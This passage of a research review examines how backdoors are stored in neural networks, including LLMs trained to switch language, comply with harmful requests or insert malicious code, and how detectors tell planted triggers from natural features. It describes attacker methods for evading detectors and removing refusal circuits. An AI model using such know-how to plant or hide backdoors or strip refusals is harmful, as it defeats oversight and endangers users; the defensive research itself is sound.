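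The autoencoders with the strongest results also had a target of about one active feature per token. If only one feature is active at the last trigger token, setting it to zero leaves just the constant b, which nearly erases the position. The model mostly continued in English afterwards, but Antoun and colleagues scored only the language of the text, not its quality. When they allowed five features per token, the autoencoder's approximation stopped most of the switching before they removed any features, so they couldn't test the features.

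Some features respond to both triggers. In the autoencoder that gave the best French result, the same feature was the best detector of both the French phrase and the German one. In the larger model, 27 layers had good detectors, and 13 of those layers had at least one that detected both triggers. The one-billion-parameter model had no shared detectors. A shared feature can't specify which language to produce, which may be one reason adding features so rarely produced German.

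Another reason, according to Antoun and colleagues, is that German makes up less than 1% of the training data and the models are worse at it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model has a direction that reliably produces German. They also trained autoencoders on data without any triggers, to imitate a defender who doesn't know the phrase, and one of the resulting features switched 93% of clean prompts to German. But with these autoencoders' approximation in place, the triggers switched only 16% of prompts to French and none to German, so there was no working backdoor on which to test whether the features were necessary.

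## When is the reliance spread over many units?

Some backdoors survive heavy pruning, or disappear only when the network loses its other abilities too. This may be because many units carry the trigger's signal. But a backdoor that relies on a few units can also be hard to prune, either because the network uses the same units for clean inputs or because the pruning method removes other units first. Most of the evidence that reliance is spread over many units comes from pruning, so it needs to be checked against these two explanations.

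### The same pruning on two backdoors

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, fine-tuned about 800 backdoored versions of six chat models with one billion to 70 billion parameters. They expected a model's general abilities to be spread over many redundant paths, because it learns them from varied data, and a backdoor to occupy a small circuit, because it comes from narrow fine-tuning. If so, pruning should destroy the backdoor first.

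The experiment used five pruning methods. Two were structured, meaning they removed whole attention heads or MLP layers. The other three set individual weights to zero: the smallest in the whole model, the smallest in each layer, or a random selection. All five are general methods for shrinking a model and don't search for the backdoor's units. The experiment therefore tests whether a backdoor is more fragile than the rest of the model, which is a weaker claim than that the backdoor depends on a small set of units.

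One backdoor made the models comply with harmful requests that they would otherwise refuse. Another made them answer ordinary requests in an extremely negative tone. Hughes and colleagues measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%. The models scored about 58% before pruning. These are the approximate results after pruning half of the units or weights:

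| Backdoor | What was pruned | ASR before | ASR after | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | Attention heads | 21% | 10% | 43–45% |
| Complies with harmful requests | MLP layers | 21% | 7% | 43–45% |
| Complies with harmful requests | Individual weights | 21% | 2% | 30% |
| Negative tone | Heads or MLP layers | 46% | 26% | 44% |

Hughes and colleagues conclude that their hypothesis holds for the first backdoor, because structured pruning cut its attack success rate by half or more while the models kept about 75% of their MMLU score. They conclude that the hypothesis fails for the negative tone, which they consider at least as widely spread across the model as general ability.

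The two results are closer than these verdicts suggest. Measured by MMLU points above chance, general ability fell by about 42% after structured pruning (from 33 points to 19). The attack success rate fell by 43% for the negative-tone backdoor and by 52% or 67% for the compliance backdoor. By this measure, the compliance backdoor was somewhat more fragile than general ability, and the negative-tone backdoor was about equally fragile. Measured by raw MMLU scores, ability fell by a smaller percentage than either backdoor's success rate.

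The fall in harmful compliance may also be largely unrelated to the trigger. An attack counts as successful only if the response fulfills the harmful request, and a damaged model may be unable to write one that does. The starting ASR of 21% was low because it averaged over many models, including some that had barely learned the backdoor. Some of the successful attacks may not have needed the trigger. Models with the most successful compliance backdoor at each model size complied with between 0% and 45% of harmful requests that didn't contain the trigger.

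### A stronger backdoor or a broken model?

When Hughes and colleagues pruned 90% of the units or weights, the attack success rate of the negative-tone backdoor rose to between 61% and 81%, while MMLU accuracy fell to 24%, about chance level. They describe the backdoor as persisting and in some cases growing stronger.

A high ASR is evidence of a backdoor only if the model shows the target behavior much less often without the trigger. Before pruning, the models with the most successful negative-tone backdoors sounded negative on only 1% to 3% of inputs without the trigger. Hughes and colleagues don't report this rate after pruning, or the rate for clean models pruned the same way.

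This gap is serious because of how the responses were scored. Another language model judged whether each response expressed "strong negative sentiment", which its instructions defined as over-the-top negative or dramatically pessimistic. It could answer only yes or no, so it could not mark a response as nonsense. If a badly damaged model repeated a few gloomy words, the judge might well answer yes.

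Three measurements on the pruned models would distinguish the main explanations:

| Explanation | Backdoored model, with trigger | Backdoored model, no trigger | Clean model, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The backdoor survived | Negative | Neutral | Neutral |
| Fine-tuning left a general negative tendency | Negative | Negative | Neutral |
| The judge calls broken text negative | Negative | Negative | Negative |

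This test would be easy to run because *ToxScreen* includes a matched clean model for every configuration. Until someone runs it, a broken model is the likelier explanation. A model that can no longer answer multiple-choice questions has probably also lost much of its ability to write the calm, relevant answer needed to avoid a negative verdict.

Damage from pruning may therefore push the two ASRs in opposite directions. It makes harmful compliance less likely because compliance takes skill, but it could make a negative-tone verdict more likely. If so, we can learn little about how widely each backdoor is spread by comparing how the two ASRs respond to pruning.

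### Triggers that share neurons with clean inputs

The spiking networks in *Temporal Poisoning* kept most or all of their backdoor after pruning that lowered their clean accuracy by only about four percentage points. The networks classify recordings from a camera that records an event whenever a pixel's brightness changes. The attacker changes only the timing of these events. In one version, the attacker moves all of a recording's events into one of its 16 time steps, without changing the number of events at any pixel. The attacker does this to some recordings of the target class and leaves their labels correct.

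The paper's explanation is that the trigger shares neurons with clean recordings, and the way spiking neurons work makes this plausible. A typical one adds its input to a stored total that leaks away over time, and fires if the total reaches a threshold:

new total = β × old total + input.

Suppose β is 0.5, the threshold is 1 and a neuron receives an input of 0.4 in each of four time steps. Its total rises to 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75, so it never fires. If the same input arrives all at once, the total is 1.6 and the neuron fires. A neuron that helps recognise the shape of a digit could therefore respond differently when the digit is retimed. Training could link that response to the target class without dedicating any neurons to the trigger.

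However, *Temporal Poisoning* pruned only one layer near the output, and it removed neurons in order of their average firing rate, a measure that ignores timing. The result shows only that the backdoor didn't depend on the least active neurons in that layer. The paper doesn't measure which neurons the trigger uses.

The role of the correct labels is also uncertain. The paper argues that a clean-label attacker never touches the weights, so the network has to learn the trigger with neurons already in use. But an attacker who falsifies labels doesn't touch the weights either. The trigger itself could explain why the reliance is spread out, since retiming affects every part of the recording. Repeating the attack with the same trigger and false labels would help show whether the labels matter.

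The result weakens one version of the spare-unit explanation. A network that has already learned its main task should be the most likely to encode a trigger in spare units. These networks had trained on clean recordings before any poisoned ones, yet removing their least active neurons didn't remove the backdoor.

*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) provides better evidence about labels. It used sparse autoencoders to find the 60 learned features that contributed most to each backdoor in a language model. In every clean-label attack, at least 23 of the 60 were "mixed" features, which also take part in ordinary processing. Dirty-label attacks relied more on features that respond sharply to the trigger. This shows that clean-label backdoors share more features with ordinary behaviour, but because the analysis always took the top 60, it can't show whether they use more features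 overall.

A backdoor can be easy to separate from the main task even when the poisoned training images are correctly labeled. In Wu and Wang's experiments on image classifiers, adversarial neuron pruning reduced the attack success rate of SIG, a clean-label attack, to 0.28% with little loss of accuracy.

Sharing can also come from the target behaviour, as with the Gaperon heads that are used for both the triggers and ordinary French or German. Lasnier and colleagues found that the head with the most overlap produced similar output in both cases. The cosine similarity of its average outputs ranged from 0.13 to 0.80, depending on the model and language, and was generally closer to zero when they compared different languages. If a trigger activates an ability the model already has, training doesn't need to create a separate mechanism for producing the output.

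*Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) describes a similar difficulty in speech models. When several tasks share one internal representation of the audio, more prominent features from the other tasks can hide those of the backdoor.

### Comments and code structure as triggers

An experiment published in July 2026 compared eight triggers of two kinds in a small model that writes Python code. The researchers trained 61 versions of the model by fine-tuning a low-rank adapter, a set of small weight matrices added to an otherwise frozen model. Three triggers, which they call semantic, were comments that a programmer might plausibly write, such as a note that someone had reviewed the code for security. The other five were syntactic, meaning changes to the code's structure, such as renaming a variable or writing 2 as (1+1). Each trigger was meant to make the model insert a malicious line.

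With 5% of the training data poisoned, the average ASR was 91% for the comments and 31% for the structural changes. Part of this gap arose because each kind of trigger had 885 poisoned functions in total, which gave each comment 295 examples and each structural change only 177. When a model learned just one trigger, the structural changes still averaged only 52%, while each comment reached about 90%.

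The researchers describe the comment backdoors as distinct circuits concentrated in attention and the structural backdoors as diffuse circuits in the MLP layers. They base this mainly on which weights changed most during training. For the comment backdoors, these were mostly the output weights of attention blocks in the upper layers. For the structural backdoors, they were the input weights of MLP blocks throughout the model. But a large change in a weight doesn't show that the backdoor depends on it.

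The ablation results don't show a difference in how many layers the two kinds of backdoor rely on. The researchers switched off the MLP output of each of the model's 20 layers in turn and counted the layers where this lowered ASR by more than five percentage points. The counts were 11, 13 and 11 for the comments and between 8 and 19 for the structural changes, and both kinds averaged about 12. These counts are noisy because there were only 40 prompts per trigger, so three changed answers were enough for a layer to count. The test also switched off only MLP outputs, so it couldn't show whether the comment backdoors relied on attention.

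The condition that set off the structural backdoors was clearly diffuse. In four of five cases, a model trained on a single structural trigger also inserted malicious code on 35% to 55% of inputs with the other four triggers, which it had never seen in training. The exception was a model trained on renamed functions, which responded at most 7% of the time. A model trained on all five triggers also inserted malicious code into 17.5% of clean functions, compared with 2% for a model trained on the comments. These models seem to have learned a vague rule, something like "this code looks unusual", though a network could implement such a rule with one unit.

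The structural backdoors were also easy to remove. The researchers divided the adapter into 80 groups of weights and restored clean values to the groups that had changed most. Restoring five groups reduced ASR to zero for all five structural triggers but left it between 50% and 88% for the comment triggers. Removing the comment backdoors required restoring ten groups.

A backdoor can therefore be diffuse without being robust. Suppose an attack succeeds if its units contribute at least 8 points to the target output. Ten units contribute 1 point each in one network and 3 points each in another, so both backdoors have a participation ratio of 10. The first fails if any three units are removed, because only 7 points remain, while the second still works with only three units left, because they contribute 9. Robustness depends on how much the total exceeds the required amount, as well as on how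 many units contribute. An ASR of 31% suggests that, for the structural triggers, the total often exceeded the required amount by little or nothing.

The comparison of five groups with ten is weak evidence, though, because removing weights in a different way reversed the order. When the researchers removed the adapter from whole layers, the three comment backdoors fell below 5% ASR after one, three and four layers, whereas they report zero ASR for the structural backdoors after five layers. Each layer contains four groups, so removing the right four groups almost eliminated one comment backdoor, although its ASR had still been 87.5% after the researchers restored the five groups that had changed most. That backdoor looked robust in the first test because the size of the change was a poor way to rank the groups.

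### Many units can write in one direction

A backdoor that involves many units may still depend on a single direction in the activations at each layer. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) remove backdoors from language models by targeting such a direction instead of a set of units. They assume the defender already knows the trigger. At each layer, they average the residual stream over the model's responses to triggered prompts and subtract the average for ordinary prompts. They then remove the part of this difference that points along the ordinary average and scale the result to length 1 to get the backdoor direction, b.

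The simplest way to use this direction is to change every matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

W′ = W − b(bᵀW).

The new matrix's output has no component along b. The change may affect every attention head and MLP neuron in the layer, but only the part of their output along b. Kim and colleagues edit layers 12 to 34 this way, with a separate direction for each layer.

They report that a single direction captures most of a backdoor's behaviour, including when the backdoor changes the sentiment of responses. Their method had the lowest average attack success rate (ASR) of the defences they compared, and reduced ASR to 0% for attacks that insert malicious code.

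This could explain why pruning half a model weakens some backdoors without removing them. If 100 heads each add the same small amount along b, removing 50 of them leaves half the signal, whereas removing the direction b eliminates all of it. The many weak heads that Kulumba and colleagues found for the French trigger would fit this explanation.

But a single direction isn't necessarily specific to the backdoor. In a model with a sentiment backdoor, b overlapped with directions involved in refusing harmful requests, and removing it made the model's answers more harmful. Kim and colleagues therefore adjust the formula to protect four refusal directions. Because b comes from the model's responses, it may also partly represent a hostile tone, whether or not the trigger caused that tone. Removing b could then stop the backdoor by making the tone harder to produce, without affecting how the model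 detects the trigger.

The experiment on Python code found no comparable shortcut in the weights. Poisoning could change each weight matrix in at most 32 independent directions, and it took 25 or 26 of them to account for 90% of the change. Removing the 16 largest directions from any one matrix didn't measurably reduce ASR. This is compatible with a backdoor signal that travels along a single direction in the residual stream. A change with many directions in one matrix can still contribute to that signal, and other matrices can supply it if one stops.

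### What predicts spread

The target behaviour seems to affect how much a backdoor shares with other backdoors. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight backdoors in the same language model, each with its own trigger of three unusual words. Two switched the language to French or German, two made the text positive or negative, and two changed it to upper or lower case. The last two each produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". The researchers then trained the model to ignore one trigger at a time and measured the effect on the other seven.

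In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Further training on text without triggers did not suppress it. But the fixed-sentence backdoors kept an attack success rate close to 100% when Bouger and colleagues removed the other kinds. If the model had learned to ignore any three odd words in a row, the fixed-sentence backdoors should have stopped working too.

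They also measured how much each removal changed the activations of every attention head and MLP block. The closer these changes were to those from removing a given backdoor directly, the lower that backdoor's ASR was after the removal. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation between ASR and the distance between the two sets of changes was 0.93. Backdoors that change the style or language of the text therefore seem to share something that backdoors using fixed sentences lack.

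It is less clear which kind of behaviour needs more units. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism, but their measure adds up changes across the whole model and doesn't count the units that a backdoor needs. Earlier results on refusals are mixed. Yu and colleagues' fixed refusal largely survived when 32 heads were ablated, whereas *SafeSeek* stopped a refusal backdoor in a similar model by removing 0.42% of its units.

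The share of poisoned data may also matter. According to *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023), image classifiers trained with 10% poisoned data had clearly separate features for triggered and clean images, and retraining only the final classification layer removed the backdoor. With 1% poisoned data, the two sets of features were mixed together, and the same retraining failed. Yet Zhang, Cheng and colleagues found that the angle between the backdoor's gradient and the main task's was almost the same with 1% poisoned data as with 50%. Fewer poisoned samples might therefore make a backdoor's features harder to separate from clean ones without changing how much its gradient overlaps with the main task's, but neither experiment measured how many units the backdoor relied on.

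The form of the trigger is probably a better guide. A fixed patch or phrase gives the network one pattern to detect, while a style has no fixed pattern, and a trigger made of ordinary features relies on whatever units already detect them. *SafeSeek* partly supports this, since the poetry trigger was the hardest to remove from Llama, though not consistently from Qwen. The evidence on correct labels and familiar target behaviours mainly suggests that the backdoor shares units with the model's normal behaviour. Both make the backdoor harder to remove without damaging the model, even if it uses few units.

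These patterns come from attacks that were not designed to evade tests of whether a backdoor relies on a few units. An attacker who controls training can deliberately make the network process clean and triggered inputs with the same units. Theoretical work also shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are planted backdoors that no efficient method can find.

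## How can a planted shortcut be told from an ordinary feature?

Ordinary behaviour can look almost as concentrated in a few neurons or channels as a backdoor does. The zebra class did in the eight-channel example, and real models contain similar cases.

Refusing harmful requests is an ordinary feature that developers train into chat models. *SafeSeek* applied the mask search it had used on backdoors to this behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing 3.03% of the attention heads and 0.79% of the neurons raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 0.8% to 96.9%. The MMLU score fell only from 69.7% to 64.2%.

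When the search could remove only neurons, removing 0.32% of them raised the success rate of harmful requests to 96.1%. Stopping the refusal backdoor in the same model had taken 0.42%, so ordinary refusal looks about as concentrated in neurons as the backdoor. It looks less concentrated than the backdoor in attention heads, since removing 8.89% of them let only 60.2% of harmful requests succeed, whereas removing 3.61% had almost stopped the backdoor.

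*SafeSeek* also isolated a circuit with 0.32% of the heads and 1.38% of the neurons that produced no harmful responses when it ran alone. This is weaker evidence than the removal result, because a model that has lost more than 98% of its neurons may write nonsense, and the safety classifier that scored the responses would not count nonsense as harmful. The removal result doesn't have this problem, since a model that writes nonsense can't comply with a request.

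### Triggers that nobody planted

In image classifiers, a class with unusually distinctive features can look like a backdoor's target class. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) gives this as a reason detectors raise false alarms. In the paper's tests, Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged clean networks in 28% of trials on CIFAR-10 and in 90% on a 40-class subset of Tiny ImageNet.

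Some features of clean models work as triggers. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) examined 56 models that other people had trained normally on clean data, and found at least one working trigger in every model and 315 in total. In one classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture made the model assign 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to a single class. In a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, the word "tomatoes" could flip the classification of 90% of the test reviews.

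In *Statistical Adversaries*, Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026) searched the ImageNet data, rather than the models, for patterns strongly linked to particular labels, and used statistical controls to discard chance correlations. The remaining patterns changed models' predictions in predictable ways across different architectures.

These studies define "natural trigger" differently. Tao and colleagues count any fixed change to the input that reliably causes the same mistake in a clean model. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) counts only features of the training data that the model learned by accident. This excludes universal adversarial perturbations, which are patterns computed to fool a model on many inputs and need not resemble anything in the data. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* prefers "natural vulnerabilities" to "natural trojans", because "trojan"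 implies that somebody intended to manipulate the model.

A defender can recognise an accidentally learned feature of the target class because it resembles that class, but a computed pattern may not resemble anything.

Natural triggers are common enough to cause serious trouble for detectors. In one round of the TrojAI competition, entrants had to pick out the backdoored models from a mixed set. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural triggers that were hard to distinguish from planted ones.

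### The trigger as one more feature

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that planted shortcuts are fundamentally difficult to tell from ordinary features. A network trained on many photographs of cats in hats will associate hats with cats, so anyone can push its prediction for a dog towards "cat" by adding a hat. If the images are realistic, the data doesn't show whether an attacker added the hats or they were in the original photographs.

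They carried out this attack on ImageNet by pasting computer-generated hats onto images of cats and leaving the labels correct. They also showed that an attacker need not change the training data at all. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a network trained on the original ImageNet predict "tennis ball", and earlier work had found that antlers make CIFAR-10 networks more likely to predict "deer". *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets* shows that ordinary objects already present in popular datasets become triggers once somebody relabels the images that contain them.

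Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence has to assume something about the data or the attack. Neural Cleanse, for example, assumes that the trigger is small, and other defences assume that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups inside the network. The idea that triggers rely on few units is the same kind of assumption.

Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. To define strength, they imagine training many networks on random subsets of the data. For a feature φ, let g_φ(k) be the average margin by which these networks favour the given label of an example that has the feature, when exactly k other examples with the feature were in the training subset. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more example:

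s_φ(k) = g_φ(k + 1) − g_φ(k).

If p training examples contain the trigger, and each network trains on a share α of the data, the assumption is that

s_trigger(αp) ≥ s_φ(αp) + δ

for some positive δ and every other feature φ that also appears in p examples.

The argument for this is that a network should not respond to the trigger if it was trained on no poisoned examples, but responds reliably if it was trained on all of them. The margin must therefore rise steeply somewhere between k = 0 and k = p. The steep part need not be at αp, however, and in one of the eight experiments it wasn't. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, p is 2,500, and a random half of the data contains about 1,250 poisoned examples. At that number, adding more poisoned examples no longer made the attack stronger, so the measured strength was close to zero and the assumption failed. When the networks were trained on 30% of the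 data instead, the strength was much higher and the poisoned examples stood out again.

With that change, the method worked in all eight experiments. In the first, removing the 10% of examples with the highest scores and retraining raised accuracy on triggered images from 19.90% to 85.06%, while clean accuracy fell from 86.64% to 85.05%. However, the method takes a lot of computation, since each experiment required 100,000 trained networks as well as the training data. It also removes the highest-scoring examples whether or not anybody poisoned the data, so it can't show whether a dataset was poisoned.

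Khaddaj and colleagues accept that a natural feature could be stronger than the planted trigger. They say the natural feature would then make a better trigger itself, so a defence would have no reason to prefer removing the planted one. This is sensible if the goal is a network that is hard to manipulate, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a supplier tampered with the network.

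The argument is convincing for a defender who knows nothing about what clean data should look like, but defenders often know more. Hundreds of photographs with an identical black-and-white patch in the corner are suspicious in a way that photographs of cats in hats are not, and a defender with an earlier copy of the dataset could compare the two versions. The argument is also about the effect of training examples, so it doesn't settle whether a planted trigger and an equally strong natural feature use the same number of units.

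### Comparing with a matched clean model

The most direct extra evidence comes from a second model, trained in the same way on the same data without the poisoned samples. The defender applies the suspected trigger to both:

| What causes the effect | Suspect model | Matched clean model |
|---|---|---|
| A planted trigger | Works | Little or no effect |
| A feature of the honest data | Works | Works |
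| A quirk of one training run | Works | Little or no effect |

This comparison works well for natural features because they tend to come from the data. Tao and colleagues attribute natural backdoors mainly to dataset composition, and Mandal and colleagues found that their patterns transferred between architectures. Investigators can also compare the units behind a prediction. If a few channels dominate the prediction "zebra" in both models, the concentration is probably ordinary.

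The kind of quirk in the last row of the table causes false alarms. Training several clean models with different random seeds would show how often one that strong arises by chance.

In three chat models that Hughes and colleagues trained to label harmful requests as "safe" when a trigger was present, the trigger worked on 83% to 100% of requests. Their matched clean models had no comparable outlier among thousands of candidate triggers.

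Defenders rarely have such a model. A defender who downloads a model usually can't see its training data, and even with the data may not know which examples to leave out. If the attacker put hats on cats and the defender leaves those pictures in, the supposedly clean model will learn the same rule, and the planted trigger will look natural.

A comparison can also fail against a more sophisticated attacker. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes backdoored models that look exactly like honestly trained ones. The attacker can plant the backdoor by manipulating only the random numbers that training uses, even if somebody verifies every other step, and the trigger is useless without a secret key. This is a different kind of impossibility from the one in Khaddaj and colleagues' argument, which is that a feature in the data could have had an innocent origin.

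### Checking whether the units serve the target class

A defender without a second model can use clean images of the target class. If that class is zebras, a channel that detects stripes should respond to the clean images and help the network recognise them, while a channel that detects a planted patch should do neither.

Liu, Shen and colleagues turned this idea into a test called symmetric feature differencing. It starts with a trigger, found by another scanner, that makes the network classify images of a victim class V as a target class T. The test then searches a late layer for the smallest set of channels that can switch the network's output in both directions. Copying these channels' activations from an image of T into an image of V must change the output to T, and copying them the other way must change it to V.

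Let v and t be images from the two classes, g the network up to that layer and h the rest of it. The mask M gives each channel a value between 0 and 1, and it must satisfy

h(g(v)·(1 − M) + g(t)·M) = T and h(g(v)·M + g(t)·(1 − M)) = V.

The test computes one mask, M₁, from clean images of V and T. It computes another, M₂, from clean images of V and the same images with the trigger. The trigger counts as natural if the two masks overlap enough:

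Σ min(M₁, M₂) > β × min(Σ M₁, Σ M₂),

where β is a threshold between 0 and 1. For example, suppose M₁ marks channels 3 and 5. If M₂ marks channel 3 fully and channel 5 at half strength, the overlap is 1.5, which equals the total of the smaller mask, so the trigger counts as natural. If M₂ marks channels 1 and 2, the overlap is zero. There is a fallback for masks that differ by accident, since a trigger also counts as natural if each mask can do the other's job on more than 80% of the images.

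The test has to work in both directions because a trigger can succeed by suppressing the features of V instead of adding those of T. It can also distinguish backdoored networks from clean ones when simpler comparisons fail. Those comparisons measure the distance between the activations of important neurons on triggered images and on clean images of T. In one example, that distance was 0.22 in a backdoored network and 0.21 in a clean one, although the masks clearly distinguished the two.

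The table shows the results for patch and polygon triggers when Liu, Shen and colleagues added the test to a scanner based on Artificial Brain Stimulation:

| Models | Backdoored models found, scanner alone | With the test | Clean models flagged, scanner alone | With the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI round 2 (276 backdoored, 552 clean) | 254 | 198 | 218 | 19 |
| TrojAI round 4 (143 backdoored, 504 clean) | 137 | 105 | 355 | 53 |
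| ImageNet (7 backdoored, 17 clean) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The test removes most of the false alarms, but in the two TrojAI rounds it also wrongly classified as natural more than a fifth of the real backdoors that the scanner had found. This can happen when a trigger uses features that also distinguish the victim class from the target class. In one such case, the two classes differed strongly in border colour, red in one and white in the other, and the planted trigger was a red polygon.

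The opposite mistake occurred in a clean network with two nearly identical classes. Almost any small disturbance could switch the network's prediction from one class to the other, so the scanner found a trigger that resembled neither class, and the test misclassified it as planted. A check for resemblance can't identify this computed kind of natural trigger.

An attacker can also deliberately make triggered images look like the target class to the network. Liu, Shen and colleagues did this by training a backdoored network with an extra penalty that made its activations on triggered images resemble those on clean images of that class. At the strongest setting that still gave a working network, the detector caught the backdoor only by also flagging 65% of the clean networks. The network's accuracy on clean images also fell, from 89% at the weakest setting to 82%.

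### Searching outside the class's own features

Class subspace orthogonalization uses the target class's clean images earlier, while the detector is still searching. Many detectors take each class in turn and look for an input, or a change to inputs, that drives the network strongly towards it. They then flag the class for which this works unusually well. Yang, Miller and Kesidis point out that a backdoor's target class can get its score from both its own features and the trigger, whereas every other class has only its own features. If the search has to avoid each class's own features, only the target class should still score well.

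The difference between a planted shortcut and an ordinary feature can be calculated exactly for a linear classifier, in which the score of class k for an input y is w_k·y. Suppose training makes w_k a weighted sum of the class's training examples, with no negative weights. For the target class, that sum includes poisoned examples, whose triggers lie partly outside the space spanned by its clean examples. The test is to find the highest score that an input of length 1 can get while being perpendicular to all the clean examples of class k. This score is always zero for an ordinary class, but for the target class it is the length of the part of w_k that the trigger added outside that space.

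Suppose the weights for zebras have length 5 and lie entirely along the zebra's own features. The target class has weights of 3 along its own features and 2 along the trigger, for a total length of √13, or about 3.6. An unrestricted search picks the wrong class, because zebras score 5 and the target class scores 3.6. The restricted search gives 0 for zebras and 2 for the target class.

Deep networks don't separate so neatly, so in practice the method uses a penalty instead of a strict rule. It first learns a mask v_t over the outputs of the last convolutional layer, S, which marks the features that class t needs. The penalty for a candidate input z is

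C_t(z) = average over clean images x of max(0, cos(S(z), v_t ⊙ S(x))),

where x comes from class t, ⊙ multiplies channel by channel and cos is the cosine similarity. A candidate that resembles the class's ordinary images gets a high penalty.

Yang, Miller and Kesidis added this to several detectors. The best results came from MMBD, which searches for the input that gives a class the largest score margin over the next-highest class. They tested it on ten clean CIFAR-10 networks and ten backdoored networks per attack, running five searches on each network. They counted a backdoor as detected only if the method also identified the correct target class.

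| Networks | MMBD | MMBD with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Clean (correctly passed) | 86% | 96% |
| Patch, works on all classes | 82% | 92% |
| Patch, works on one class | 66% | 96% |
| Warping, works on all classes | 90% | 88% |
| Warping, works on one class | 0% | 20% |

The penalty reduced both false alarms and missed backdoors, which changing the threshold can't do. This supports the idea that ordinary class features were causing both kinds of error. The attacks were also hard to detect, because the researchers used the lowest poisoning rates that still produced an effective backdoor, 0.1% for the patches. But the penalty did little for the warping trigger, and most of the backdoors in the last row still escaped detection.

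An attacker could try to defeat this method by building the trigger from the target class's own features. Yang, Miller and Kesidis tested this with random pieces of a dog's face as the trigger and "dog" as the target. As they made the pieces more visible, the similarity between triggered images and clean dog images rose from 0.40 to 0.64, close to the 0.67 between one clean dog image and another. The method still detected the backdoor in 90% of trials. Perhaps the network also learned features of the pasted pieces that real dogs lack, such as sharp edges. The result may not extend to other triggers, since the red polygon shows that resemblance can hide a backdoor from a different test.

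### Trying the trigger on every source class

Natural triggers often work because two classes are similar. In one clean ImageNet network, a small patch showing the eye and beak of a junco made the network classify 78% of hummingbirds as juncos. A planted trigger typically works on images of any class, because the attacker puts it on images from many classes. So a trigger that also makes the network classify lorries and teapots as juncos seems more likely to be planted.

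But both kinds of trigger can behave in either way:

| | Works on almost every class | Works on one class |
|---|---|---|
| **Planted** | Ordinary patch attack | Mixed-label attack |
| **Natural** | The patch that Tao and colleagues found | Junco patch on hummingbirds |

A patch in the lower left affected almost 94% of validation images in a network that nobody had poisoned, so an effect on most images can't prove that somebody planted the trigger.

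Yang, Miller and Kesidis designed the mixed-label attack in the upper right. As usual, the attacker puts the trigger on images of one class and relabels them as the target class. The attacker also puts it on images of other classes but leaves their labels correct, which teaches the network to ignore the trigger on those classes. A small number of these extra images reduced detection of patch backdoors on CIFAR-10 from 96% to 70% for MMBD with the penalty, and from 94% to 48% for Neural Cleanse. Because the attacker intends the trigger to have a narrow effect, finding that an effect is narrow doesn't rule out a backdoor.

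### Removing the units

If a few units exist only to carry a trigger, ablating them should stop the attack and change nothing else. Ablating an ordinary feature should reduce accuracy on the clean inputs that need it. For example, if a scanner mistakes a stripe detector for a backdoor, ablating it will make the network worse at recognizing zebras.

The choice of clean inputs is therefore critical. Suppose the test treated harmful requests as the trigger and refusal as the target behaviour. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing *SafeSeek*'s units stops almost all refusals but lowers the MMLU score by only 5.5 points, so refusal would look much like a backdoor. The score changes little because MMLU contains few requests that a model should refuse. Average accuracy can be similarly insensitive in an image classifier. With 1,000 equally common classes, misclassifying every image in one class lowers the average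 by at most 0.1 percentage points. A fair test has to report accuracy on the target class separately and include clean inputs that contain whatever ordinary feature the units might detect.

A planted trigger can also fail the test. The Gaperon language triggers would, because removing the heads used for both the triggers and ordinary text also damaged the models' German. Side effects on clean inputs therefore show that the units have an ordinary function, but the units may also carry a trigger.

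Planted and natural triggers may also respond differently to retraining. Liu, Shen and colleagues found a trigger in each of five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, then trained the networks to ignore it. Afterwards, the smallest trigger they could find was on average 5.1 times as large as before in the backdoored networks but 2.3 times as large in the clean ones, which also lost more accuracy. They think natural triggers, the kind found in clean networks, are harder to remove because these triggers reflect real similarities between classes. Ten networks are too few to establish this. Tao and colleagues also report that retraining removed the natural backdoors they studied with less than a 2% loss of accuracy.

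### Swapping the trigger for a harmless pattern

A network may react to any disturbance of a certain size, whatever its pattern. To check this, the defender replaces the suspected trigger with another pattern of the same size in the same place. If a grey square works as well as the suspected trigger, the network is generally fragile.

*ToxScreen* compares real triggers with random tokens in backdoored language models. Hughes and colleagues inserted about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, where the trigger would normally go, and measured each token's attack success rate on about 150 prompts. When they ranked the real trigger among these tokens by success rate, it came first in 14 of the 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

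The test fails when a model is easy to manipulate in general. In a Qwen3-4B model trained to label harmful requests as safe, 97% of the random tokens produced the wrong label. The trigger ranked first, but that is weak evidence when almost every token works. In a version of the same model with a backdoor that suppresses refusals, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues note that such general weakness is unusual and worth reporting, even though it hides the trigger.

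Passing the swap test shows that the pattern matters, but not that someone planted it, because natural features pass too. For example, a tennis ball will probably produce the answer "tennis ball" more often than a grey disc of the same size.

### ToxScreen's curvature ratio

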